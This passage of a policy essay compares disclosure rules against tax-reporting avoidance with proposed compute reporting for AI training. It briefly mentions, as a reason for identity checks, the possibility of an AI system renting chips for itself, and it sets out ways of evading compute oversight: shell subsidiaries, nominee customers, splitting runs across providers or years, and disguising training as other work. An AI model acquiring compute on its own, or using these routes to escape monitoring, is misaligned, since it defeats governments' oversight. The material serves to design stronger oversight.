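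The later starting date in the EU and Britain excludes some golden passport sales. The French woman bought her passport in 2016. Under the model, a firm that sold it to her as a way around the CRS would have to report the sale if her account held at least $1 million. The EU and British rules don't require this because they start two years after her purchase.

### Who sends a disclosure to whom

The adviser often works in a different country from the one where the tax is owed. In June 2019 the OECD published its *International Exchange Framework for Mandatory Disclosure Rules on CRS Avoidance Arrangements*, which contains a draft agreement between tax authorities for passing disclosures on to the country owed the tax. The draft is modelled on the agreement for exchanging CRS data.

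Suppose a London firm sets up a company with a hidden owner for a client in Oslo. The firm reports the structure to HMRC, which sends the report to the Norwegian tax authority because the client is tax resident in Norway. This became possible only after Norway signed the disclosure agreement on 26 November 2024, according to Orbitax's *Norway Signs Multilateral Agreement on Exchange of Information on CRS Avoidance Arrangements*. If that agreement works like the CRS agreement it is modelled on, the two countries still exchange reports only after each has completed the formalities and accepted the other as a partner.

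Orbitax describes the exchange as annual. If so, the client's country may not get the report quickly even if the adviser meets the 30-day deadline. The Norwegian authority might wait many months for a report that HMRC received within weeks.

Few countries have signed the agreement to exchange information on CRS avoidance. IFC Review's *Jurisdictions agree to exchange information on digital platforms and CRS avoidance* (2022) reported 16 signatories in November 2022. Adding Norway brings the total to at least 17, compared with well over 100 countries that exchange CRS data.

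The first 16 signatories are harder to identify. Countries signed a second agreement, on income from digital platforms, at the same time, and Orbitax's *Multilateral Exchange Agreements Signed on Income Earned on Digital Platforms* gives a single list of names for both. The list includes Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg. It also includes Norway, which at that point had signed only the platform agreement, so a name on the list does not prove that a country had agreed to exchange disclosures.

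Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, the UAE, the United States, France and Germany had signed neither agreement. If the London firm's client lived in Lyon and France still had not signed, HMRC could not send the report under the agreement. It could still send it under a tax treaty, but an official would have to decide to do so in that case.

EU countries put their DAC6 reports in a central directory that every member state can consult. Britain is no longer part of that system, but Ireland is, so the French authorities could find a Dublin adviser's report without France having signed the OECD's agreement.

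Outsiders can't easily tell which pairs of countries have started to exchange disclosures. The OECD's *Tax Transparency Resource Centre*, a web page with links to its standards and agreements, lists active exchange relationships for the CRS, digital platforms and multinational companies' country-by-country reports. For the disclosure rules, it lists only signatories, though some exchanges may well be taking place.

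### From a signature to a working law

The Cayman Islands took part in the 2022 signing, but more than a year later the government was still consulting on its regulations. It published responses to a second round of comments in January 2024. The next step was to bring the regulations into line with the OECD's model, according to a note by the law firm Harneys, *Cayman Islands Introduces The Mandatory Disclosure Rules For CRS Avoidance Arrangements* (2024). Fund managers, insurers and others had asked what "intermediary" and "client" meant, and the government promised guidance.

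The government also gave examples of what might be avoidance:

- a transaction so elaborate that avoiding CRS reporting is the logical explanation
- a transaction that makes no commercial sense otherwise
- owners who each hold 24 per cent of a company where the reporting threshold is 25 per cent
- a customer who refuses to explain a transaction or structure when asked

The last example gives a firm a reason to report even if nobody admits anything, but it would not help with the French woman, who had an explanation ready. Harneys describes the examples as arrangements that might exist "solely" to avoid the CRS. A firm that took that word literally would report much less than the model requires, because an arrangement is reportable under the model if it has the effect of avoiding the standard. Someone with a golden passport can nearly always point to another purpose, such as easier travel.

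The Cayman government was stricter than the OECD's model rules on one point, telling firms that they need not notify the clients they report, so an evader may get less warning.

### What the European reports reveal

By November 2024 the EU's directory contained over 60,700 arrangements, according to Ciferi, a commercial glossary. This total is a poor guide to hidden accounts because it covers all five categories. A&L Goodbody cites an estimate that 35 per cent of DAC6 reporting falls under category A, which includes schemes that use standardised documents for many clients. The tax firm ATOZ (2026) calls this category a significant source of "defensive" reports, which advisers file to protect themselves rather than because they see much risk.

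If each report counts under only one category, the other four account for about 39,000 reports in total. Category D probably makes up a small part of these, since B, C and E cover ordinary corporate tax planning. The main official assessment, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025), covers 2018 to 2023 but does not break the reports down by hallmark. HMRC does not appear to publish a count either, although a British figure would be more informative because it would cover only CRS avoidance and opaque structures.

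National totals can also reflect how cautious advisers are. VATupdate's *Is DAC6 partially invalid* (2023) reported several thousand filings in the Netherlands, supposedly the most in the EU. Many multinationals have holding companies in the Netherlands, so it should have many arrangements to report. But Ciferi gives the maximum Dutch penalty as €870,000, against €25,000 per violation in Germany, and an adviser facing the Dutch penalty has much more reason to report a doubtful case.

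The reports are not easy to use. The Commission found both overreporting and underreporting, and found that member states interpret the same hallmarks differently. Much of the information arrives as free text, which a computer can't readily match with a taxpayer's file. The reporting form also does not require advisers to identify the non-EU countries involved. This omission is serious for category D, because a scheme that moves an account out of reach of the CRS often depends on a particular country outside the EU. A French official who reads that a client "transferred assets to a foreign institution" needs to know whether the institution is in New York or Zurich.

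Tax authorities mostly use DAC6 data to look for risky patterns rather than to calculate anyone's tax. The Commission also found that member states do not effectively monitor or publish the results of using the data, so there is no good public record of how many audits the reports have led to. It accepts that results are hard to attribute to the reports, because officials combine them with other information. The performance indicators it hopes to make more binding cover the directive's first four parts but not DAC6.

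The Commission's estimate of benefits has a similar gap. It values EU tax cooperation at about €6.8 billion a year, with €1.2 billion from exchanging data on income and financial accounts and €5.6 billion from multinationals' country-by-country reports, which leaves nothing for DAC6. DAC6 may still have value, since the estimate would not capture schemes it deterred people from selling, but the official case for its benefits does not rest on money recovered.

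The cost of DAC6 is also uncertain. The 2025 evaluation put the cost of all the rules to businesses at €604 million a year, including €550 million for CRS reporting, which leaves at most €54 million for everything else, including DAC6. Seven months later, the European Commission's proposal to revise the directive put the cost of DAC6 alone at up to about €340 million a year. If advisers file around 15,000 reports a year, as Ciferi's total roughly implies, each report costs less than €4,000 by the first estimate and up to about €23,000 by the second.

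The higher figure mostly concerns large companies. Arthur Cox reports that exempting around 3,000 multinational groups would save about €300 million a year. The burden of DAC6 is therefore a weak argument against category D, which could exist without most of that expense, as it does in Britain.

### Penalties that governments set for their own advisers

The earlier calculation can be repeated for a promoter who would earn €50,000 from a scheme and would lose the sale by reporting it. Under the Dutch maximum penalty, the promoter gains from staying silent only if the chance of discovery is below about 6 per cent. Under the German maximum, the promoter gains even if discovery is certain, as long as the silence counts as a single violation. Real penalties may be well below the maximum, and a firm also has its reputation to lose, but the difference between the two maximums is large enough to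 affect what advisers report.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU policies and spending, warned in January 2021 that national penalties might not deter banks from breaking the CRS rules. The Commission then proposed minimum penalties as part of DAC8. The Council, where member states' governments vote, rejected them.

In November 2024 the auditors found that member states applied DAC6 inconsistently. They recommended that the Commission start legal proceedings where there was enough evidence that a country's penalties were manifestly inadequate. In its 2025 evaluation, the Commission agreed that the problem persists, but it mainly offered to discuss the penalties with member states. A country whose advisers profit from weak enforcement has little reason to agree to stricter enforcement, and it can block a common minimum penalty on its own because EU tax law requires unanimity.

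### Category D in the planned revision

The June 2026 proposal would delete category A and keep category D, where its main effect would be on D2, the hallmark for hidden ownership. At present, advisers in different countries can disagree about how much staff or office space gives an entity enough substance to escape this hallmark. The proposal would have the Council set the criteria in a later act. According to Arthur Cox, this could take up to five years, and D2 would apply without common criteria in the meantime.

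Matheson's *Recasting DAC* notes that the proposal would add no hallmark aimed specifically at shell companies. The EU had considered a separate directive on them, known as Unshell, but withdrew it in June 2025. The proposal does address the missing countries, since the Commission insists that advisers should systematically report when a non-EU jurisdiction is involved.

Deleting category A should make category D reports easier to find. It might also increase their number, because an adviser who used to file a doubtful scheme under a vague hallmark would have to decide whether it belongs under a specific one. But some advisers would stop filing, and the tax authority would lose an occasional useful report along with the defensive ones.

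The DAC6 changes would apply from 1 January 2028. According to Matheson, the target for agreement is the finance ministers' meeting on 11 December 2026. But in late November, Paperjam's *L’Omnibus fiscal et la refonte des directives DAC* still described the outcome of the negotiations as uncertain.

### What a small number of reports could mean

If Britain or the EU published figures showing only a few dozen reports of CRS avoidance a year, the low count could have several explanations. Supporters of the rules could conclude that promoters had given up, while critics could conclude that promoters were ignoring the rules. Advisers might also interpret the rules so narrowly that little seems reportable, or there might never have been many schemes.

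| Explanation | What else should then be true |
|---|---|
| Promoters gave up | Advertisements and new schemes decline after the rules start, but not in countries without them |
| Promoters keep quiet | Audits and leaks turn up unreported schemes whose promoters knew what they were selling |
| Advisers interpret the rules narrowly | Their files contain reasoned opinions that a scheme is not reportable, and the same scheme is reported in one country but not in another |
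| There was little avoidance | Random checks on accounts find few false tax residences, including accounts from before the rules and in countries without them |

The last explanation has some evidence against it. When the OECD published the model in 2018, it cited tax authorities' investigations, leaks and academic work as evidence that advisers were still designing and selling ways around correct reporting. This shows that such schemes existed, but not how many. The Commission's finding of underreporting supports the second and third explanations, but it concerns DAC6 as a whole and might be mostly about companies.

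Leaked records could provide a better estimate. Suppose a leak from a company administrator reveals 50 schemes that EU advisers should have reported under category D, and officials find only five of them in the central directory. Advisers then reported one in ten. If the directory contained 300 genuine category D schemes in total, the real number would be about

300 × 50 / 5 = 3,000

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch again. It works only if schemes in the leak are as likely to be in the directory as any others. An administrator that attracts secretive clients would probably have a smaller share of its schemes reported than average, which would make the estimate of 3,000 too high. Officials would also have to read the advisers' files on the 45 missing schemes to tell which advisers hid a scheme and which honestly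 thought the rules didn't cover it.

A leak can't show how much the rules deter avoidance, because a scheme that nobody sold leaves no records. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare places before and after they adopted the rules. Langenmayr and Zyska's deposit data cover ten havens, including Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Switzerland and Hong Kong. If disclosure deters people from using golden passports to hide accounts, deposits from passport-selling countries should fall in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man after each adopts its rules, relative to the same countries' deposits in Switzerland and Hong Kong. Some of the money might move from Jersey to Switzerland, which would make the rules look more effective than they are, so researchers would also have to check whether total haven deposits from those countries fell.

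## How computing use could be reported to the wrong country or not at all

A government that wants to know who is training a powerful AI model can face the same problem as the French tax authority. The company with the information may be abroad and may know little about its customer beyond what the customer has said. No international system like the CRS covers computing power ("compute"). But some AI laws already apply only above a certain amount of compute, and researchers have proposed that cloud companies check their customers and report on them, much as banks do.

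### Why governments might want these reports

Developers train advanced AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many rent the chips from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should make these companies identify their largest AI customers. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so the biggest customers are probably building the most advanced models. Egan and Heim worried about models that could help people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and about foreign armed forces renting chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Governments can also control cloud access more easily than exported chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

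Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much compute a customer has used without looking at the customer's data. They have to ask customers who they are and what they are using the compute for, as a bank asks about tax residence. Egan and Heim accept that a statement of purpose is hard to verify, partly because some companies sell "confidential" computing, which prevents even the provider from seeing what the customer does.

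Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Egan and Heim point out that some specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons even though they need little compute. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same results with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the dangerous models.

### What is law and what is only proposed

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they don't have to report each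 training run. Neither law requires a report from the cloud company that rents out the chips.

The United States came close to such a duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers to verify foreign customers' identities, to make foreign resellers of their services do the same, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. According to FedScoop, the reports would have included the customer's name, address, telephone number and IP address. The department left the exact technical threshold for later.

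In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule since.

However, the same bureau has put a narrower rule into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips knowing they will go to such a data centre needs a licence. A data centre that later starts to serve these customers also needs one.

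*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export rules. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

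This is an export control, not a general reporting system, so a data centre with only German customers has nothing to report under it, however much compute they use. But to comply, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers, as a bank must when a company opens an account.

Researchers have proposed stricter rules than governments have. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues as the most restrictive proposal in the literature. The agreement, which no government has adopted, would limit unmonitored clusters of chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s.

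| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would have to act | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers notify the Commission | More than 10^25 operations |
| California's law | Law | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | More than 10^26 operations |
| US rule on remote access | Law since 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres get a licence | About 760 H100s serving companies from listed places |
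| US rule on cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalised | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Not set |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Researchers' proposal | Cloud companies check their largest customers and report high-risk ones | Initially the compute used for models such as GPT-4 |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Researchers' draft | Governments monitor clusters of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent |

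Egan and Heim mention a July 2023 bill in Congress that would have prohibited support for the remote use of restricted chips by customers in China or Macau. They opposed a complete ban because it could push those customers to cloud companies outside the United States, where the US government would learn even less about them. No federal statute requires cloud companies to report large training runs.

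### Five weaknesses of the CRS and their counterparts

Suppose a group of countries agreed on a compute version of the CRS. Cloud companies would ask each large customer where it is headquartered and report its training runs of at least 10^26 operations to their own government. That government would then pass each report to the country the customer named. Each weakness in the table exists in the CRS and has a plausible equivalent in this hypothetical system.

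| Weakness in the CRS | Counterpart for compute | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys residence papers and names the wrong country | A developer forms a subsidiary in a favoured country and rents chips through it | The report goes to the subsidiary's country |
| A nominee hides the owner of an account | A nominee customer rents chips for somebody else | The report names the nominee |
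| The account is with an institution that doesn't report | The chips belong to a provider that the rules don't cover | There is no report |
| The owner splits a balance between unrelated banks | The developer splits a training run between providers | Each part is too small to report |
| An account or payment gets a label that exempts it | The customer describes training as a different kind of work | The provider thinks that it has nothing to report |

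#### Subsidiaries

Lindau, an invented AI developer in Munich, doesn't want the German government to know about its next model. It forms a subsidiary in Dubai, which rents chips from a cloud company in London and lists Dubai as its headquarters. The London company reports the training run to the British government, which sends the report to the United Arab Emirates instead of Germany.

Lindau's subsidiary may not have to lie about where it is based, as the French woman did to her bank, because it really is an Emirati company and could have an office and a director there. The question about headquarters is therefore too weak unless it also covers the parent company, as it does in the November 2026 rule. Even then, the owners could put a new holding company in Dubai above the whole group and leave the researchers in Munich, whereas a person who wants to change tax residence honestly usually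 has to move house.

The French woman never needs to tell anyone about her account, but a company like Lindau that spends heavily on training a model usually wants to sell it. Germany would then learn about the model, though rather late. False reporting is therefore less attractive to ordinary commercial developers than to someone who wants to use a model in secret.

#### Nominee customers

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify any person who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer or exercises substantial control over it. Five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to notice that one of them controlled the company.

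Providers would have collected basic information from every customer but verified only foreigners. American customers would have been exempt from verification unless the account had a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. An American who secretly rented chips for Lindau would therefore have seemed not to need verification, much as a local residence permit can stop a bank from asking about other countries.

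The proposal dealt better with wilful ignorance. It counted a provider as knowing something if the provider was aware of a high probability that it was true, and this awareness could be inferred from a refusal to look at the facts. A provider that suspected a customer was a front therefore couldn't protect itself by not asking. The bureau took the definition from its existing export rules with little change.

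#### Providers outside the rules

The 2024 proposal did not treat a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as an American provider, so a foreign customer could have stayed outside the proposal's main duty by renting from the subsidiary instead of the parent. Some companies had argued that covering subsidiaries would exceed the president's order, which concerned threats to the United States from American services.

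A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to report its computing use. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their own use, but the developer would then be the only source of information about itself. The CRS has a similar weakness when the financial institution that should report on a family is the family's own investment company.

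Membership would also matter more than it does for the CRS, which operates without the United States. Most large compute providers are American, as Egan and Heim noted in 2023, so a system without the United States would miss much of the computing use it was meant to count.

### One training run, four providers

The threshold in the invented system is 10^26 operations. Suppose Lindau plans a run of exactly that size, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about what an H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its rated speed. The run then needs

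10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 30,000 chips, that takes 96 days.

If Lindau rents all the chips from one provider, the provider has to report the run. If it rents 7,500 chips from each of four providers, each one supplies 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. All four know they have a very large customer, but none has to report anything. The total is the same, but no government learns of it unless somebody combines the four providers' records. The company with $400,000 in the earlier example avoided a CRS review in the same way.

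American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by breaking up their deposits, a practice called "structuring" that Congress later made a crime. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicts that cloud customers will try to split up their computing use in the same way. A single provider should find it relatively easy to notice a run spread over its own data centres, but separate providers would have to share information about their clients to detect a run split between them. These providers compete with each other, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing.

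The number of parts Lindau needs depends on what the rule counts. A threshold in operations limits the total amount of computing, while a threshold in chips limits its speed, so a developer willing to take longer can stay below the chip threshold with fewer sites. The table applies four possible thresholds to the same run, although the rules and proposals that inspired them don't all cover German customers or cloud companies.

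| A site or provider must report if it supplies | Parts needed for a 96-day run | Parts needed for a two-year run |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations | 2 | 2 |
| At least 10^25 operations | 11 | 11 |
| More than about 760 H100s | 40 | 6 |
| More than 16 H100s | 1,875 | 248 |

Two years is a long time to train a model that competitors may overtake in months, so the 96-day column is more realistic for a commercial developer. Splitting a run across sites is also technically harder, because the sites have to exchange results over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines a well-resourced developer that accepts this difficulty to stay under a limit on cluster size.

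The November 2026 rule partly addresses splitting. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Forty sites working on one model might well count as linked if one company runs them. It is less clear whether they would if they belonged to forty companies that each see only their own part. The law firm recommends that the industry comment on how the counting works.

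According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, larger runs make matters worse for the authorities because a larger run needs more providers when the threshold is fixed. This is true of the paperwork, but Lindau would also have to find more companies with thousands of spare chips, and each additional company increases the chance that somebody asks what the chips are for.

Splitting compute among providers works only against rules that count each provider's share separately. The EU AI Act requires Lindau to add up all the compute that went into the model, whoever owns the chips, so using four providers makes no difference. If Lindau doesn't report the total, it breaks the law. Reports from providers are meant to catch a developer that does this, but they fail when the compute is split.

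Spreading a training run out to avoid detection would also fail if the record were on the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of what they are training, and an inspector later checks a random sample of chips for these snapshots. It proves that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by using more chips for the run. With twice as many chips, each does half the work and is less likely to hold a snapshot, but there are twice as many chips on which to find one.

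If the count restarted each January, a run could also escape reporting by spanning two years. A run on 30,000 chips that began on 14 November would do half its work in each year, and neither half would reach the threshold. Annual reports would also be slow. A run that began on 1 January 2026 would end in early April, but on the CRS timetable the report might not arrive until the end of September 2027, almost 18 months after Lindau had its model.

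### When training looks like something else

Even if the four providers shared their records, they would still have to recognise that each was hosting part of a training run. The same chips can train a model or answer users' questions with a finished one, so if a rule covers only training, Lindau has a reason to say that it is answering questions.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that a customer may try to disguise training as other work, which undermines the defence against splitting work across providers. Combining reports helps only if each provider can classify the work on its own chips. The disguise has physical limits, because training includes a step that takes about twice as many operations as running the model, and therefore more energy. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are connected,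 which the provider knows without reading any data.

A label that was accurate at first can also become misleading. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A company with both an online shop and an AI laboratory could truthfully say that it needs chips for recommendations, and later use some of them for something else. A bank has a similar difficulty with an investment company that falsely presents itself as active.

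### Export-control cases from 2025 and 2026

No compute reporting system has existed long enough to produce a record of evasion like that of the CRS. The closest evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls limit who may have the chips rather than requiring reports of computing use, but both depend on knowing who is behind a customer. Recent cases show that sellers often fail to find this out, or that the law did not require them to ask.

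The clearest of these cases involve foreign subsidiaries. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to two companies in California with Chinese parents. One is among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent. A Californian address is evidence of where a company is, but not of who owns it, just as a St Lucian passport is evidence of citizenship, but not of tax residence. Chinese ownership alone does not prove that either company sent chips to China.

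Official approval doesn't guarantee that anyone knows the customer. The Tom's Hardware article *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military. A cloud company that relied on such an approval would be like a bank that trusts a tax residence certificate.

In other cases the equipment ended up with companies or institutions that the controls were supposed to keep it from:

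- In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would finally receive servers.
- In November 2026, Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities on a US blacklist had obtained the company's chips.
- The same month, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre had a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, among the most powerful the company makes.
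- In December 2026, The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation, traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui.

Nvidia told the reporters in the last case that it had followed the rules and would track its chips more closely. It may have followed them, since a manufacturer can check its buyer properly and still not know what happens two sales later. A cloud company has the same problem when its customer resells computing time.

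Most of these cases became public because journalists searched company and purchasing records, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. Journalists can sometimes find a server because, unlike a bank account, it is a physical object, but somebody who only rents time on a chip leaves much less for them to find.

For a long time, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

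According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency was trying in August 2026 to find out how common such access was. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, had drawn attention to the gap in the export controls. The companies that rented the chips didn't need a false address or a nominee, because the controls gave data centres no general duty to tell the US government who their customers were.

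The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will end up elsewhere, but exempts American-owned companies. Chinese customers that rented openly now have a reason to hide who they are. If one of them rents through a Malaysian company and the data centre fails to discover the Chinese parent, it will see no reason to apply for a licence.

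## A high-risk list and a disclosure duty for computing use

The OECD responded to false tax residence by telling banks which residence and citizenship schemes to distrust and by asking countries to make advisers disclose the avoidance arrangements they sell. Researchers have proposed checks on who is behind a cloud customer, but apparently nobody has drafted a version of the OECD's list or disclosure rules for computing use. The attribution test, list criteria and hallmarks below are therefore adapted from the OECD's work, and no government has endorsed them. The test case is Lindau, an invented Munich developer that wants to hide a training run from the German government.

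### Five facts instead of a registered address

Since November 2023, US controls on advanced chips have depended on where a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are, as well as where the buyer itself is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Lindau could get around such a test by making its Dubai holding company the ultimate parent of the whole group.

A stronger test would combine several facts that are hard to move at the same time.

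| Fact | What a provider could ask for | Lindau's true answer after the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately controls the customer | Share register, shareholder agreements | Founders who live in Munich, through a Dubai company |
| Where its headquarters are | Directors' addresses, board minutes | Dubai on paper, Munich in practice |
| Where the people who train the model work | Payroll records, login locations | Munich |
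| Who pays | Bank statements, funding contracts | German investors |
| Who receives the trained model | Contracts, delivery address for the files | The team in Munich |

The customer would have to name every country that any of these facts points to, and each of those countries would receive the report. This follows the amended CRS, which requires customers to declare every tax residence. Lindau would gain nothing by moving its headquarters unless it also changed the other four facts.

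Egan and Heim proposed collecting much of this evidence. Their scheme covers directors, beneficial owners, unclear sources of funding, login addresses and large data flows to a country of concern. They would use it to identify high-risk customers rather than to decide which government to inform. They also want proof that a legal entity is behind each account, in case an AI system tries to rent chips for itself. Customers probably already have the ownership papers because their banks ask for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies already collect a lot of customer information for billing.

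The last fact is the hardest to check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. Lindau could also leave the model in the data centre and use it from Munich. The provider would mostly have to rely on a signed statement, as a bank does with tax residence.

Informing every country also creates a commercial risk for the customer. A start-up with founders in Paris, engineers in Toronto and investors in New York would have its plans reported to three governments, any of which might favour a competitor. The rule could ignore countries with less than a quarter of the staff or funding, but some customers would then keep their share in a country just below that threshold. It would be safer to limit the report to the customer's name, the dates and roughly how much computing it used.

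Ownership tests are also politically fragile. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US duty to report companies' real owners would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. In September 2025 the Commerce Department applied some export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, but suspended the change within six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

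### Which jurisdictions to list

The OECD lists a scheme if it offers low tax and requires little presence. A compute list could include a jurisdiction if both of these are true:

- A company can get a status there that exempts it or its provider from reporting or licensing, without real activity of its own.
- The authorities don't act on reports about such companies, for instance because they refuse to receive them or never investigate.

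"Real activity" could be defined as in the OECD's disclosure rules, which don't count staff or offices that exist only to pass the test. This standard is harder to meet than a fixed number of days or employees. The second criterion, refusal to receive data, restores a factor that the OECD left out of its published tests.

The closest existing list is American and consists of the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires chip export licences. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Unlike the OECD's list, which concerns where customers claim to live, the American list concerns where chips go. It also has harsher consequences, since countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they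 buy, while an OECD listing carries no sanctions. Governments therefore have more reason to reform, and to lobby, if they are on the American list than if they are on the OECD's.

The American rule creates its own favourable status by exempting American-owned companies, as long as someone files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. If a Chinese buyer could get this exemption through an American nominee with an empty office, the United States would meet the first criterion for the high-risk list. The United States is unlikely to list itself, so it would be better for an international body to write the list, provided that it also reviewed countries outside the reporting system, which the OECD did not do in 2018.

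Egan and Heim suggest that providers treat customers from countries on the FATF's money-laundering blacklist as high-risk. In August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Checking the list takes almost no effort, but anyone creating a front company would set it up in a different country.

The OECD removed entries from its list quickly and mostly without explanation, which suggests how to run a compute list. The new body should send its findings to each government before publication, publish the evidence, and remove an entry only when a reform works in practice. It should list a particular status, such as a licence from one free zone, so that a country can mark or repair it, as Panama did with its investor permits. It should check for new entries on a fixed schedule, since the OECD's early changes were all deletions.

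Cloud companies need such a list less than banks do. A bank can't question every customer closely, but in 2023 Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover only a handful of models. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars, and sales teams usually negotiate them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Lindau's run would cost about $139 million. A provider can ask a customer like that all five questions, whichever country the customer names. Governments would then use the list mainly to identify which foreign approvals not to trust.

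### A general test and five hallmarks

The disclosure duty could start from a test modelled on the OECD's. An arrangement would have to be disclosed if it is reasonable to conclude that it is designed to hide, is marketed as hiding, or has the effect of hiding a large use of compute, or the people behind it, from a government entitled to the report. As under the OECD's rules, the arrangement would also have to undermine the purpose of the reporting duty, so a developer could still choose a smaller model to stay below the threshold without having to disclose it.

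| Hallmark | Example | Harmless arrangement that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Splits one project between providers, sites or years | Four contracts, each for a quarter of a run | Universities pool small grants of computing time |
| (b) Uses a customer without real activity to hide the user | A shell company rents chips for a developer | A reseller tells the provider who its customers are |
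| (c) Moves work or chips to a provider or country outside the rules | A run starts in London and continues where nobody has to report it | A developer moves to cheaper electricity and reports the run itself |
| (d) Labels training as exempt work, or changes the use later | Chips ordered for shopping recommendations train a chatbot | A shop retrains its recommendation software |
| (e) Gives someone other than the named customer control of the model | An undisclosed option to buy the model for one euro | A client openly commissions a model |

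The university example is real. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart, using two makes of chip, because universities receive computing time separately for each facility. The model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next piece of text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training in one place (lower is better).

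Palanciyan and colleagues call the method "operational rather than competitive". Their model had only about 0.6 billion parameters, so the loss of quality could be quite different at Lindau's scale. The project matches hallmark (a), but it was far too small to report and hid nothing, so it would not meet the general test. Someone who wanted to hide a run could use similar software.

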